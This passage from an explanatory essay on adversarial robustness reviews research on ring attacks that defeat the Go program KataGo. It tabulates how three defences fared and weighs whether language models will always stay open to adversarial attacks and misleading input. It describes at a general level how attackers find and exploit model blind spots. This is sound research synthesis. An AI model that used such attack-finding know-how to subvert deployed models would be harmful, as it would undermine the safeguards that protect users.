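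Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first was the developers' continued practice from ring positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer.

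| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
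| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped. The newly trained attacker almost always lost once KataGo searched more, and KataGo nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the last attacker from those rounds, trained with 26% of the computation used for the defended program, still won often, even against a long search. To a person, the rings in these attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo hadn't learned the general pattern from the many examples in its training.

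The third defence tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that its convolutional network couldn't judge large rings properly because it builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. The new program didn't use a convolutional network and played at the level of top humans, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits the blind spots they share.

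These results show that great ability isn't enough for robustness, but they don't show how vulnerable language models must be. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. Language models also learn from far more varied material. Someone can explain the ring trick to a novice Go player in a few sentences, but KataGo can't use such an explanation. A language model could use a written explanation or warning, although the warnings that Becker and colleagues tried only partly undid the damage from false passages.

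### Is the problem permanent?

Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and co-author of the study by Nasr and colleagues, said that researchers in this field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". Ten years of failed defences is strong evidence that the problem is hard, and 12 defences for language models were later defeated too.

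"Nowhere" is an exaggeration, even for images. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 image classifier with about 1 billion parameters that labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and 71% under a standard attack. The 71% was more than ten percentage points better than earlier work. The attack changed each pixel by at most 4/255, which is hard to see, but it still fooled the classifier on roughly 15% of the photographs it otherwise labelled correctly.

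The optimistic arguments are mostly about how much computation attack and defence require. Howe and colleagues think that attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it, if the trend they found continues. Zaremba and colleagues are hopeful about giving models more time to reason, which also improves ordinary answers, whereas many earlier defences made them worse. They don't claim that their models are unbreakable.

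The Go results only partly support these hopes. Searching ahead, which is roughly a Go program's version of reasoning for longer, made the attacks succeed less often but didn't stop them. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. By December 2023 KataGo had done more than twice as much of it, yet a new ring attack won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, compared with 47% before. The attackers had also trained more by then, so this doesn't show that KataGo's extra training was useless.

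Tseng and colleagues think it is more promising to find attacks with less computation. Training KataGo to resist any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks during the nine rounds took 18 times as much as defending against them. With faster ways to find attacks, a developer could train against many more of them and might eventually cover enough. But attackers could use the faster methods too.

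Some misleading input will probably always exist for any system that answers open-ended questions. People can be misled too, and about half of their answers to the original riddles were wrong. But none of the theories establishes whether attackers will always have the resources to find such an input. Bubeck and Sellke's bound falls as models grow, developers can rewrite unclear rules, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how hard the search is.

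Most of this evidence also concerns models that don't change during an attack. Wang and colleagues trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about a model with fixed parameters. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for attacks and update the model or its filters while the attacker is still searching, but this would help only if the company noticed the attack in time. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences of this kind for Go.
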